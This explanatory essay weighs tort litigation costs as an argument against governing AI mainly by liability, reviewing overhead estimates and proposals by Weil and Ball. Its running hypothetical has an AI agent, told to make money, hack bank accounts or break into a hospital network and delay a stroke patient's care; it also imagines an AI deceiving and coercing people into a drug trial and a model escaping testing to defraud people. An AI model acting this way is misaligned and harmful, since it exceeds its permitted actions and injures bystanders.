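# The cost of running the tort system as an argument against governing AI by liability

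## What is liability-first AI governance, and what does a tort claim cost to run?

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for damages. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges have made most of it case by case in disputes over car crashes, unsafe premises, medical errors and defective products. Liability-first governance would make tort law the main instrument of AI policy, ahead of licensing or detailed rules, by requiring developers to pay for the harm their systems do. Critics, including the AI policy writer Dean Ball, object that lawsuits are expensive to run and that much of the money spent on them never reaches injured people. The strength of this objection depends on what the money pays for and what liability is meant to achieve.

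### A bystander's injury

To show how existing law might apply to AI, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe a user who tells a model to make money. The model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. Suppose the model instead breaks into a hospital's network to use its computers. The emergency department's systems go down, so a stroke patient is treated two hours too late and loses the use of her left hand. She has never used the model and has no contract with its developer.

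The missing contract does not bar her claim. Tort law requires people and companies to take reasonable care towards anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, and negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take that care. The patient is the claimant, the person who says they were injured and seeks payment (called the plaintiff once a suit is filed). She would have to show that the developer was careless, that its carelessness caused her injury, and that this kind of injury was foreseeable. Courts look to precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry customs for guidance. If the developer skipped a test all its competitors run, that would be evidence of carelessness.

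A developer that ran all the usual tests might owe the patient nothing. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains why by analogy with a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed so large a car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil likewise expects courts to examine an AI developer's precautions, but not its decision to release a poorly understood system at all. The patient therefore has to identify aוspecific precaution that the developer failed to take, and the developer holds the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group with its own model liability bill, calls this an impossible burden.

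Under strict liability, defendants are liable for the harm they cause, however careful they were. The rule applies to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. The patient would still have to prove that the model caused her injury, but not that the developer was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could conceivably class frontier AI development as "abnormally dangerous" and apply this rule. They note, however, that judges are reluctant to add activities to the list and usually drop strict liability once a dangerous object has left its maker's control. A model that runs on the developer's own servers has arguably not left the developer's control. The patient might also sue under product liability law, which mixes strict and negligence-like rules. Courts have more often than not declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one, but that may be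 changing. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which the court let a product liability claim over a chatbot go forward.

The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity goes on. *The Economics of U.S. Tort Liability*, a Congressional Budget Office primer (Beider and Elliott 2003), gives the example of a manufacturer whose defect rate is low enough to count as non-negligent. Under a negligence standard, the manufacturer does not pay for the injuries its remaining defects cause, so it has no reason to consider them when it decides how many units to make. Strict liability gives it that reason, but potential victims who expect full compensation then have less reason to protect themselves. That drawback matters for the hospital, which could have patched its network, but not for the stroke patient, who could have done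 nothing.

### Weil's proposal and the gap-filler view

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) treats AI risk as a negative externality, because developers collect the revenue from a powerful system while other people carry part of the risk. The textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. A tax does this well for carbon dioxide, since the harm from an average ton is fairly easy to estimate but a particular flood is very hard to trace to a particular emitter. For AI, Weil thinks nobody can price the risk of a given training decision in advance, but when a system hurts someone, the harm will often be traceable to it. He would therefore make developers pay for harm after it happens, under strict liability.

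Weil adds an insurance requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. Before deploying a system, a developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover it at an affordable price, or persuade investors to put up enough capital for self-insurance (paying claims from its own funds). Weil admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation.

Insurance runs out for the worst cases. No court can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or brings down the legal system, so a developer thinking only of its finances would ignore harm beyond that point. Weil's answer is to add punitive damages (damages beyond the claimant's loss) in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. He imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a risky drug trial. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in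 all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

and dividing it among the participants gives each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000.

The punitive award is 200 times the compensatory one. Weil concedes that courts dislike such multiples and that current doctrine requires malice or recklessness, and he wants courts or legislatures to change the rule. The award also depends on the 0.2 percent estimate, and would be a tenth of the size if the jury had settled on 0.02 percent. Weil replies that a regulator also needs an estimate of the risk, and has to make it before anything has failed. That is fair, but a regulator does not have to defend its estimate in front of two teams of paid experts with $2 billion at stake, and disputes of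 that kind make litigation expensive.

The scheme also depends on near misses. Weil calculates that if a thousand near misses occur for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to a thousand times the largest insurable sum. If only ten occur, punitive damages probably cannot give developers enough reason to reduce the most extreme risks. He also accepts that tort law handles some harms, such as election interference, badly whatever damages courts award.

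Van der Merwe and colleagues would give tort law a smaller role, filling the gap until regulation arrives and supporting it afterwards. If they had to choose between the two, they would "probably" choose regulation. They see advantages in tort. Courts can judge each case on its facts while an agency is still revising its rules, and an industry will find it harder to capture many courts than one regulator. But a victim may never learn that an AI system was involved in her injury, and doctrine develops slowly, partly because most claims settle before a judge rules. Liability might also deter the wrong developers, since the firms that most underrate their own risks will be the least afraid of being sued.

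Weil accepts much of this but answers that legislation could set the liability rules in advance and that insurers would be more cautious than the developers they cover. Both sides want legislatures to act and would keep some liability alongside some regulation. They disagree about whether a regulator could write rules good enough for AI policy to rely mainly on them. Weil doubts it, because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. For the argument about cost, the two positions differ in how much AI policy would depend on tort claims and the threat of them.

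### US law in December 2026

For now the patient would have to rely on ordinary tort law. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that state tort law could already hold AI companies to account, and he urged Congress to add strict liability (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026).

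Lawsuits are already testing how far the law goes. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent does damage, or how careful its developer has to be. Weil told reporters that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, yet "no one could be liable under current law". Ohm's confidence and Weil's worry are compatible, because a negligence claim in the hospital case can fail against both the developer and the user if the developer took ordinary care and the user meant no harm.

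Several bills would change this, including the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley. It would let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or a product that was unreasonably dangerous or defective. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, and would override state law only where the two conflict. The summary's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", so it is unclear how well a bystander would fare. The tracking site BillTrack50 lists the bill's last action as referral to committee on 29 September 2025.

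Newer proposals fit the patient's case better. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

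### From injury to payment

Suppose the patient goes to a lawyer. She probably cannot pay by the hour, so the lawyer works for a contingency fee, which is an agreed share of whatever she recovers and nothing if she loses. The lawyer's first expense is establishing that an AI agent took down the hospital's systems, whose model it was, and who had started it. Much of the evidence belongs to companies that don't want to share it.

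Once she sues, the developer hires defence lawyers. If she also sues the user and the hospital, each of them needs a lawyer too. Both sides then pay experts. A computer forensics specialist reconstructs the break-in, an AI researcher testifies about what precautions were normal, and a neurologist estimates how much of the damage the two lost hours caused. Under strict liability, the parties might not need the AI researcher, but they would still need the other two experts.

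If the developer has an insurer, the insurer investigates the claim, sets money aside, supervises the defence and decides what to offer. All the insurer's customers pay for this work through their premiums, which must also leave a profit. The part of the premium that covers operating costs and profit is the cost of risk transfer. A self-insured developer avoids the insurer's margin but still has to defend and handle the claim. Taxpayers pay for the judge and the courtroom.

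Most claims never get as far as a verdict. Beider and Elliott report that trials decided only 3 percent of the tort cases that ended in federal district courts in fiscal year 2000. Among cases in large counties' state courts that did reach a verdict in 1996, the average time from filing to completion was 22 months. These numbers are old, but the reason for settling has not changed: a settlement saves both sides the cost of a trial. Say the patient would win $1 million, and each side would spend another $150,000 to get to a verdict. If both put her chances at 30 percent, she should accept anything above $150,000 and the developer should offer anything up to $450,000, so there is plenty of room for a deal. If she thinks her chances are 60 percent and the developer thinks 10, she will want at least $450,000 and the developer will stop at $250,000. In general, talks fail when

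(*p* − *q*) × *D* > *c* + *d*,

where *p* and *q* are the claimant's and the defendant's estimates of her chance of winning, *D* is the damages at stake, and *c* and *d* are what each side would still have to spend. Unsettled law gives the two sides more room to disagree about *p* and *q*. Early AI claims will therefore probably cost more to resolve than later ones, once courts have answered the basic questions.

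### Which costs count, and against what

The part of the payout that the patient keeps is a transfer payment. It moves from the developer or its insurer to her, leaving society as a whole neither richer nor poorer. The lawyers' and experts' time is a real cost, because they could have spent it on something else. Beider and Elliott note, however, that part of the legal fee is also a transfer if some market imperfection keeps fees artificially high.

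The claimant share is the percentage of direct tort spending that claimants keep after paying their lawyers. Overhead is the rest of that spending, which covers both sides' legal costs and insurers' expenses and profit. Estimates usually leave out the courts' own costs, which are thought to be small.

Direct spending is money spent on particular claims. Liability also has indirect costs that claim files don't record. The developer may spend months on extra testing or hold a model back, and customers may give up a useful service because liability has raised its price. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out a less welcome reaction, in which developers avoid investigating or recording risks for fear of creating evidence against themselves. Indirect costs can still be justified. If the extra testing would have kept the agent out of the hospital, it was probably worth the money, and delaying a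 dangerous model is part of what Weil wants liability to do. Data on trials and settlements also omit the main economic benefit of liability, which is the injuries it prevents.

Whether overhead is too high depends on the aim of liability. If the aim is compensation, overhead matters directly because money spent on lawyers and insurers does not reach the patient, and a public fund might deliver it more cheaply. Deterrence depends instead on how much the developer expects to pay. Ideally, according to Beider and Elliott, a potential injurer should expect to pay one dollar more for each extra dollar of harm it causes. The share that reaches the patient does not change the developer's incentive, though overhead is still part of what society pays for deterrence.

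Fairness is harder to measure. Many people think the company whose system injured the patient should be held responsible even if a public fund could pay her faster, and they may accept some overhead for that. Fairness also concerns people who never make a claim. Beider and Elliott cite an analysis of 30,000 medical records from New York in 1984 that found only 1.5 percent of the likely victims of medical error had sued. The rest received nothing from the tort system and generated no overhead, so a claimant share doesn't count them.

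## How much of the money spent on tort claims reaches injured people?

National estimates for the United States, based on data from 1985 to 2020, put claimants' share of the money spent on tort claims between 46 and 57 percent. The range is narrow, but the studies do not all measure the same spending. RAND researchers counted only lawsuits. Later studies start from insurance premiums, and the most recent of them estimate claimants' lawyers' earnings using a ratio that appears to date from 1986.

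### Lawsuits in 1985

The oldest estimate comes from the Institute for Civil Justice at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. In *Costs and Compensation Paid in Tort Litigation*, Kakalik and Pace (1986) estimated that tort lawsuits cost between $27 billion and $34 billion in 1985, and that plaintiffs received about half of it. They counted suits in state and federal courts of general jurisdiction, so their total excludes claims that settled before anyone sued. It includes both sides' legal fees, the running costs of the courts, and the value of the time that litigants and insurance staff spent. The institute received pooled grants from corporations (including insurers), foundations, trade associations and individuals.

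Plaintiffs receive half of the spending on average, but the share varies widely by type of case. Hensler reports in *Trends in Tort Litigation* that plaintiffs received about 52 percent of the spending in car accident suits and 43 percent in other tort suits. Workers exposed to asbestos received 37 percent of the spending in their suits through 1982.

Hensler, then the institute's research director, links these differences to how settled the law was and how much each side had at stake. People filed about half a million car suits a year under rules that had barely changed, so lawyers and courts could handle them by routine, often in arbitration. In product liability and malpractice suits, the law was changing and the stakes were large. A manufacturer that expected more suits over the same product also had a reason to fight the first one. In the asbestos cases, lawyers had to gather evidence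 covering long periods to show that manufacturers had been negligent, and a trial could decide a company's future. *Trends in Tort Litigation* (Hensler, Vaiana and colleagues, 1987), a RAND report with the same title, warns that averaging over all these cases is misleading. An early AI claim would probably resemble a product suit more than a car suit, because the law is unsettled and a developer with millions of users has the same reason to fight.

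The RAND figures also depend on what the researchers counted. In car suits, the parties' own time made up 8 percent of the spending and the courts another 2 percent. Later studies leave both out. If RAND had done the same, the claimants' share for car suits would have been 58 percent instead of 52.

The share of money reaching injured people was not obviously shrinking. According to Hensler, compensation had been growing by about 17 percent a year in non-car cases, compared with 15 percent for transaction costs. In car cases, compensation had been growing by about 12 percent and transaction costs by 6 percent.

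### From lawsuits to premiums

The lowest national figure, 46 percent, comes from Beider and Elliott's primer for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). They took it from Tillinghast-Towers Perrin, an actuarial and management consulting firm that regularly published estimates of tort costs. Most tort money passes through insurers, so Tillinghast started with the insurance industry's financial data. It added estimates for self-insured firms from specialised studies and used its own database for medical malpractice. Unlike RAND's method, this one includes claims that never reach a court.

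Tillinghast estimated that the tort system cost $205.4 billion in 2001, or 2.04 percent of gross domestic product. Claimants received 46 cents of each dollar, with 22 cents for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, and 24 cents for noneconomic harm, such as pain and suffering. The other 54 cents was overhead, of which 19 cents went to claimants' lawyers, 14 to the defence and 21 to insurers' administration. Cheaper litigation would only partly reduce insurers' administration, which made up nearly two-fifths of the overhead.

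The total leaves out exceptional payments, such as the tobacco settlements, and awards that insurers cannot cover in some states, including some punitive damages. It also omits court costs, which RAND estimated at 1 percent of direct spending.

### What no-fault schemes cost to run

A no-fault scheme pays people for certain injuries without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Beider and Elliott calculated that overhead took about 20 percent of spending in state workers' compensation programmes, which cover injuries at work, and 15 percent in the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Both shares are far below tort's 54 percent.

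The two overhead figures treat claimants' legal fees differently, however. The workers' compensation figure is the share of employers' costs that is not paid out as benefits, so a fee that a worker pays a lawyer out of those benefits counts as money that reached the worker. The tort figure counts such fees as overhead. Treating them the same way as in workers' compensation would cut tort overhead from 54 percent to 35. Tort would still cost more to run, but the gap with workers' compensation would be 15 percentage points instead of 34.

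Beider and Elliott note that the 20 percent figure omits lawyers' fees, which were reportedly rising as workers' compensation rules grew more complicated. They also doubt that a no-fault scheme for injuries in general could match that figure. An employer's insurer usually knows whose workplace an injury happened in. A general fund would have to decide which injuries qualified and, to charge dangerous firms more, which firm had caused each one. In the hospital case, the fund would still have to pay for the computer forensics.

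The fund's overhead would also look low partly because it was doing less investigation. Plaintiffs' lawyers look for the causes of injuries because they earn money when they find one. Without them, Beider and Elliott warn, people with delayed or indirect injuries might never realise that they had a claim.

### The Chamber of Commerce's estimates

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, has paid for the main recent estimates through its Institute for Legal Reform, which campaigns for limits on lawsuits. In the *ILR Research Review* (2026), the institute's president welcomes its latest study as supplying "yet more powerful arguments to drive change in the civil justice system". The Brattle Group, an economic consultancy, does the calculations. The sponsor's interest is a reason to check them, and Brattle publishes enough of its working for readers to do so.

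McKnight and Hinton (2022), in *Tort Costs in America*, estimate that tort costs came to $443 billion in 2020. They begin with *T*, the premiums that would insure all the liability in a category, including liability that firms in fact carry themselves. Insurers' filings to state regulators show what part of their premiums goes on losses (*L*, the payments to claimants before lawyers take their fees) and what part goes on handling and defending claims (*D*). The rest of the split follows from three formulas:

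claimants' lawyers = 4/3 × *D*

claimants = *L* − 4/3 × *D*

cost of risk transfer = *T* − *L* − *D*

In insured commercial liability, excluding vehicles and medical care, premiums were $96.3 billion, losses $60.1 billion and defence costs $12.5 billion. Claimants' lawyers' fees, estimated at four thirds of defence costs, took $16.7 billion of the losses. That left claimants with $43.4 billion, or 45 percent of premiums. The $23.7 billion of premiums not spent on losses or defence was the cost of risk transfer.

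The table converts the dollar amounts in McKnight and Hinton into percentages. It omits the small liability part of homeowners' insurance, and rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Type of liability, 2020 | Total ($ billion) | Claimants | Claimants' lawyers | Defence | Risk transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 17.5 | 27% | 34% | 25% | 13% |
| Commercial, insured | 96.3 | 45% | 17% | 13% | 25% |
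| Car and other vehicle | 196.5 | 55% | 6% | 5% | 34% |
| Commercial, self-insured | 129.3 | 60% | 23% | 17% | 0% |
| All | 443.0 | 53% | 15% | 11% | 21% |

A developer with liability insurance would fall in the second row. That row's 45 percent is close to RAND's 43 percent for non-car suits, but the two figures are not independent. The claimants' legal costs in the table were estimated from the four-thirds ratio rather than observed. McKnight and Hinton credit that ratio to "a RAND study", and a later Brattle report using the same method cites Kakalik and Pace's work from 1986. Tillinghast's 19 and 14 percent have almost the same ratio, which could be confirmation or could come from the same source.

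The estimated share that reaches claimants depends heavily on the assumed ratio of claimants' legal costs to defence costs. For 2020, the share would have been 57 percent if claimants' lawyers had cost only as much as the defence, and 46 percent if they had cost twice as much. Changing this assumption alone covers the whole range of national estimates.

The formula also makes the medical figure hard to believe, because it assumes that claimants' lawyers earn a third more than the defence costs. Insurers spend a lot on defending doctors, including against claims that end in no payment. For 2020, the formula therefore gives claimants' lawyers $5.9 billion of the $10.7 billion in awards, or 55 percent. Contingency fees are rarely close to that, and lawyers earn none on failed claims. If the lawyers had taken a third of the awards, medical claimants would have kept 41 percent of total spending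 instead of 27 percent, the worst figure in the table. A 41 percent share would still be poor, but the method accounts for much of why the reported figure is so low.

The 60 percent for self-insured firms needs even more care, because the 15-point gap between it and the figure for insured firms comes entirely from an assumption. McKnight and Hinton had no separate data on how self-insured firms split their spending, so they used the same proportions as for insured firms and set the cost of risk transfer at zero. Removing risk transfer from the insured row also gives 60 percent. The gap is therefore not evidence that AI developers could deliver more of each dollar by paying claims themselves. McKnight and Hinton acknowledge that their assumption is a simplification, since self-insured firms have to hold reserves and manage their own risks, and some pay outside companies to administer claims.

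In car claims, unlike medical ones, insurers' operating costs and profit take a larger share of the spending (34 percent) than lawyers on both sides do (11 percent). The pandemic probably raised the insurers' share that year. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *False, Inflated Drivel* (2022), a response from a consumer group that defends the right to sue, describes how people drove less while car insurers refunded only a small part of their premiums. Fewer crashes with similar premiums would lower the claimants' share even if each claim cost the same to handle as before.

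A study of insured injury claims in Texas by Joni Hersch and Kip Viscusi, cited by McKnight and Hinton, provides a check on the overall figure. Hersch and Viscusi found that legal and administrative costs came to 75 cents for every dollar claimants received, which means claimants received 57 percent of the total.

### Other editions

Brattle's first national study, *Costs and Compensation of the U.S. Tort System* (Hinton, McKnight and Powell, 2018), also put the claimant share at 57 percent, out of a total of $429 billion for 2016. The 2022 edition changed several data sources and cut the 2016 total to $350 billion, so the four-point difference between the 2018 study's share for 2016 and the later figure for 2020 does not show that the claimant share fell.

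The third edition gives a higher total, $529 billion for 2022. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's publicity for it (2024) leads with that total, the cost per household and a forecast of almost $1 trillion by 2030, but omits the share that goes to claimants. A summary from CLM, an association for people who handle insurance claims, also omits that share. It divides the total into $296.5 billion for general and professional liability, $215 billion for car claims and $17.5 billion for medical liability.

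For commercial vehicles, Brattle's *Tort Costs in America* (McKnight, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) estimates that claimants received 62 percent of the money spent in 2022, with 21 percent going on legal costs and 16 percent on insurance. This is the later report that cites Kakalik and Pace, and the Institute for Legal Reform described it as its latest in early 2026. The equivalent figure in the 2022 edition was already 64 percent, well above the average for all torts, so the 62 percent doesn't show that the tort system has become more efficient.

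### The "tort tax"

Firms that expect to pay for injuries can raise their prices to cover the cost. Critics of the tort system call this a tort tax, a phrase that the writer Peter Huber helped to popularise. The Chamber expresses the same idea as a cost per household. For 2020, McKnight and Hinton divide $443 billion by 122.4 million households to get $3,621 each. McKnight and colleagues put the 2022 figure at over $4,200 and explain that households pay it indirectly through the prices of goods and services.

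More than half of this "tax" is compensation. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, objected in 2005 to an earlier report that counted transfer payments as costs, and the Center for Justice & Democracy repeats the objection against the Chamber. If whoever caused an injury does not pay the medical bills, the injured person, her health insurer or the taxpayer has to. Excluding compensation reduces the 2020 figure from $3,621 to about $1,690 per household. McKnight and Hinton say that their "tort costs" include compensation and that they do not measure the value of the injuries liability prevents, but both qualifications are lost when the per-household figure is quoted alone.

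The Center for Justice & Democracy also quotes harsher criticism of an earlier report, *Jackpot Justice*, which the Pacific Research Institute published in 2007. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner used the word "fictitious" about it, and the law and insurance scholars Tom Baker, Herbert Kritzer and Neil Vidmar wrote of numbers "without scientific merit". These criticisms don't automatically apply to Brattle's study, which leaves out indirect costs. *Jackpot Justice* put the cost of the tort system at $865 billion a year, almost twice Brattle's total for 2020.

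Some of the group's own objections are stronger. Car claims make up 44 percent of the $443 billion, and in most of them nobody sues or hires a lawyer. The car total also includes payments that drivers receive from their own insurers, for example under no-fault cover, which are not tort claims. These are good reasons not to treat the total as the cost of lawsuits, but excluding all car claims would lower the claimants' share for 2020 only from 53 percent to 52.

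Other objections are weaker. The Center for Justice & Democracy finds it absurd that tort costs rose in 2020, when most courts had closed. But McKnight and Hinton use insurers' estimates of what the year's injuries will eventually cost, and delaying a trial does not eliminate those costs. The Center replies that insurers have often overestimated their losses. If they did so here, the total would stay the same, since it is based on premiums, but claimants would have received less than 53 percent of it and insurers would have kept more.

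Of the disputes over what to count, the one over insurers' own costs affects the claimant share most. The Center for Justice & Democracy argues that agents' commissions, advertising, executives' salaries and profits are not tort costs. Leaving out the whole cost of risk transfer would raise the claimant share for 2020 from 53 to 67 percent. That is reasonable for measuring how much of the money lawyers and litigation use up, which is about a quarter of total spending on Brattle's figures. But it goes too far as a way to measure what liability costs the people who pay for it, because firms buy liability cover in case someone sues them.

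## What do critics of AI liability conclude from these figures?

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) uses the CBO's figures to question whether tort law should govern AI development. He writes that victims receive roughly half of the compensation awarded in tort litigation, while the federal vaccine programme delivers 85 percent. He concludes that tort law does not always compensate victims justly or make firms bear the cost of the harm they do.

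### Half of what?

Ball describes the "roughly 50%" as a share of the compensation awarded, but the CBO's figure is a share of all direct spending, which also covers defence lawyers and insurers. On the CBO's numbers, claimants received 46 cents of each dollar spent and their lawyers 19, so claimants kept 46/65, or 71 percent, of the money paid to them. A patient who wins $1 million is therefore more likely to take home about $700,000 than the $500,000 Ball's description implies. "Roughly 50%" is fair as a description of total spending, and slightly generous to tort, since claimants received only 46 percent.

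The figures support Ball's point about compensation but not his point about incentives, because incentives depend on what the developer pays, not on what the patient keeps. His better reason for doubting the incentives is that courts have awarded very different damages for similar injuries, which makes it hard for a firm to know what a given harm will cost it.

Overhead is a small part of Ball's case. He gives it one paragraph, and neither of the essays on liability that he published in February 2025 contains an overhead percentage. If overhead were decisive, it would also count against the liability that he wants to keep, which would require lawyers and insurers too. Ball thinks tort law is suited to harm done by people and businesses that use AI, and he accepts that a developer should probably pay if its model escapes during testing and defrauds people.

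Ball's main objection is to making developers pay when customers misuse a general-purpose technology. Victims of telephone fraud, by comparison, cannot sue the phone company. He doubts that the foreseeability requirement in negligence law would protect a company selling human-level intelligence, since almost any human wrong would be foreseeable. He also expects claimants to sue whichever firm has the most money. His example is Manus, a Chinese startup's agent that ran on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If a business using Manus had injured someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however little it had contributed to the injury.

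Ball also worries that judges and juries without expertise would write the first real standards for AI. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, the first of the February essays in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, opens with a groundskeeper who developed cancer after a broken hose covered him in the weedkiller Roundup. A San Francisco jury awarded him $289 million, which appeals cut to $21 million, although the Environmental Protection Agency rated the chemical an unlikely carcinogen. Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that courts are too slow for AI. None of these objections depends on the claimant share.

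### Seventy to eighty cents

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gives a much higher overhead figure in *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, an essay written after the AI LEAD Act was introduced in September 2025. According to the essay, lawyers and administration take 70 to 80 cents of every tort dollar, which would leave claimants with 20 to 30 cents.

The same sentence puts the growth in tort costs at 7 percent a year between 2016 and 2022. That figure appears to come from the Chamber of Commerce's data, in which costs rose from $350 billion to $529 billion over those six years, or 7.1 percent a year. But the Chamber's consultants put overhead at only 47 percent in 2020, so the figure of 70 to 80 cents must come from somewhere else.

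Other published estimates don't supply it either. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell collected estimates of claimants' share of each dollar that ranged from 37 cents, for asbestos suits, to 57 cents. Peter Huber, whom the R Street Institute quotes as a liability expert, put the share at 40 cents for product liability, which implies overhead of 60 cents. Overhead does reach 70 cents or more in a few places, such as the Chamber's medical category, where a doubtful formula produces the result. It also does in litigation over the DPT vaccine (against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus), which cost about five dollars in legal expenses for every dollar of compensation. Neither example is a fair basis for a general claim about tort law.

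One guess is that the number comes from misreading the Texas study, which found 75 cents of costs on top of each dollar that claimants received, not 75 cents out of each dollar. Whatever its source, the number is about one and a half times the usual national estimate.

### The academic case against product liability

Overhead matters far more in Polinsky and Shavell's argument than in Ball's. They ask whether product liability adds enough safety and compensation, beyond what people would have without it, to justify the expense. They assume that courts apply the law without bias and measure damages correctly, so their conclusion would stand even if Ball were wrong about juries.

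Polinsky and Shavell argue that firms already have reasons to be careful, because customers avoid dangerous products and regulators set standards. In existing studies of three widely sold products (small aircraft, cars and the DPT vaccine), they found no statistical evidence that liability had made any of them safer. They also point out that many victims have their own insurance, and that about half of the compensation is for pain and suffering, which people don't normally choose to insure against. They weigh these small benefits to safety and compensation against roughly a dollar of legal and administrative costs for each dollar a victim receives, which they compare to a cash machine that charges $100 for a withdrawal of $100.

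In their most striking case, liability raised the price of the DPT vaccine twenty-fold, and over a million fewer preschool children were vaccinated, with no improvement in the vaccine's safety.

As the vaccine case suggests, litigation costs can also push prices too high. Suppose a widget costs $10 to make and causes $1 of expected harm. People should buy it only if they value it at more than $11. If the manufacturer and the buyer each expect 40 cents of litigation costs, the effective price is $11.80, and someone who values the widget at $11.50 won't buy it. Without liability, however, buyers who underestimate the danger will buy too many widgets.

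To compare the two mistakes, let *H* be the expected harm from each unit and λ the fraction by which buyers underestimate it. Polinsky and Shavell assume that each side's litigation costs are a third of *H*. The effective price is then wrong by

λ*H* without liability, and

(2 − λ)*H*/3 with liability.

The two errors are equal when λ is one half. Liability therefore improves buying decisions only if people underestimate the risk by more than 50 percent or overestimate it by more than 100 percent. The 50 percent threshold depends on litigation costs. If each side spent a fifth of *H* instead of a third, the threshold would fall to 33 percent.

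Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that the safety studies compared strict liability for defective products with the older rules, chiefly negligence. Nobody had measured how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all, yet Polinsky and Shavell suggest that this might be the better policy for many widely sold products. Goldberg and Zipursky also object that markets and regulators are judged by a lower standard than tort law. Customers can take years to learn of a danger, and defective Bridgestone/Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people before the recall. If tort law and regulation duplicate each other, that is as much a reason to drop the regulation as to drop tort law.

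They also argue that compensation can be valuable even when the victim keeps only a small part of it. In one of their examples, a driver named Jones breaks his shoulder when his brakes fail, and $70,000 of his losses are uninsured. He settles for $60,000. His lawyer takes $20,000 and his insurer reclaims $10,000 for bills it has already paid, which leaves Jones $30,000. That covers less than half of his uninsured losses, but it could still matter a great deal to him.

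This reply is a better defence of existing tort law than of Weil's proposal, because the move to strict liability that Weil wants is close to the change that the studies measured. Goldberg and Zipursky themselves cite a book by Don Dewees, David Duff and Michael Trebilcock, which concluded that moving from negligence to strict product liability had not brought significant, socially desirable safety gains. A defender of Weil's proposal has to explain why AI would be different.

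### Injured strangers

One possible difference is who gets hurt. The stroke patient was never the developer's customer, and Polinsky and Shavell accept that the case for liability is stronger when a firm injures strangers. A pizzeria that poisons its customers loses business, but one whose delivery drivers hit pedestrians probably doesn't. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to $23.6 billion in the next quarter.

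Polinsky and Shavell's price calculation also gives a different result when the victim is a stranger rather than the buyer. Buyers who ignore the harm to other people act as if they underestimated it by 100 percent. With λ = 1, the formulas give a price that is wrong by *H* without liability and by only *H*/3 with it. This excludes the direct cost of litigation, which Polinsky and Shavell think is just as high when the victim is a stranger. They do not conclude that liability to strangers is worth its cost.

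Market pressure might give strangers some indirect protection, because a company would hesitate to use an agent known for breaking into hospitals. But it would hesitate partly because the hospital could sue it, so removing liability would also remove some of that pressure.

Even for customers, the argument fits AI less well than it fits drugs or aircraft, because it relies on regulation as well as markets. Ball himself describes AI as spreading with "very few tailored governance mechanisms". A family suing over a chatbot is in the position of a customer, but no agency has tested the chatbot the way the Food and Drug Administration tests a vaccine.

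### What the alternatives would cost to run

Ball would replace part of tort law with voluntary certification. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards, and developers could choose to join one and undergo a yearly audit. Certified developers would have a safe harbour, meaning that nobody could sue them in tort over other people's misuse of their models unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke that body's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection.

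Ball expects his scheme to have lower transaction costs than traditional government regulation because he thinks private organisations can monitor and enforce rules more cheaply. He does not estimate those costs or compare them with tort's. Someone would have to pay for the commission, the private bodies' staff and testing, and the developers' compliance work every year, whether or not anyone was hurt. None of that money would go to injured people, so the scheme would have a claimant share of zero by the measure Ball applies to tort law. That measure is unfair to a scheme meant to prevent injuries, and it is also unfair to tort law to the extent that liability prevents them.

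Some disputes would still go to court. A claimant alleging gross negligence would need much of the same evidence about the developer's precautions as before. The hospital case would also raise the question of what counts as misuse. Ball keeps developers liable for harm from their own internal use of a model, but here a customer was running the model and had not asked it to cause harm. The patient might have to litigate whether the safe harbour applied before she could argue about anything else.

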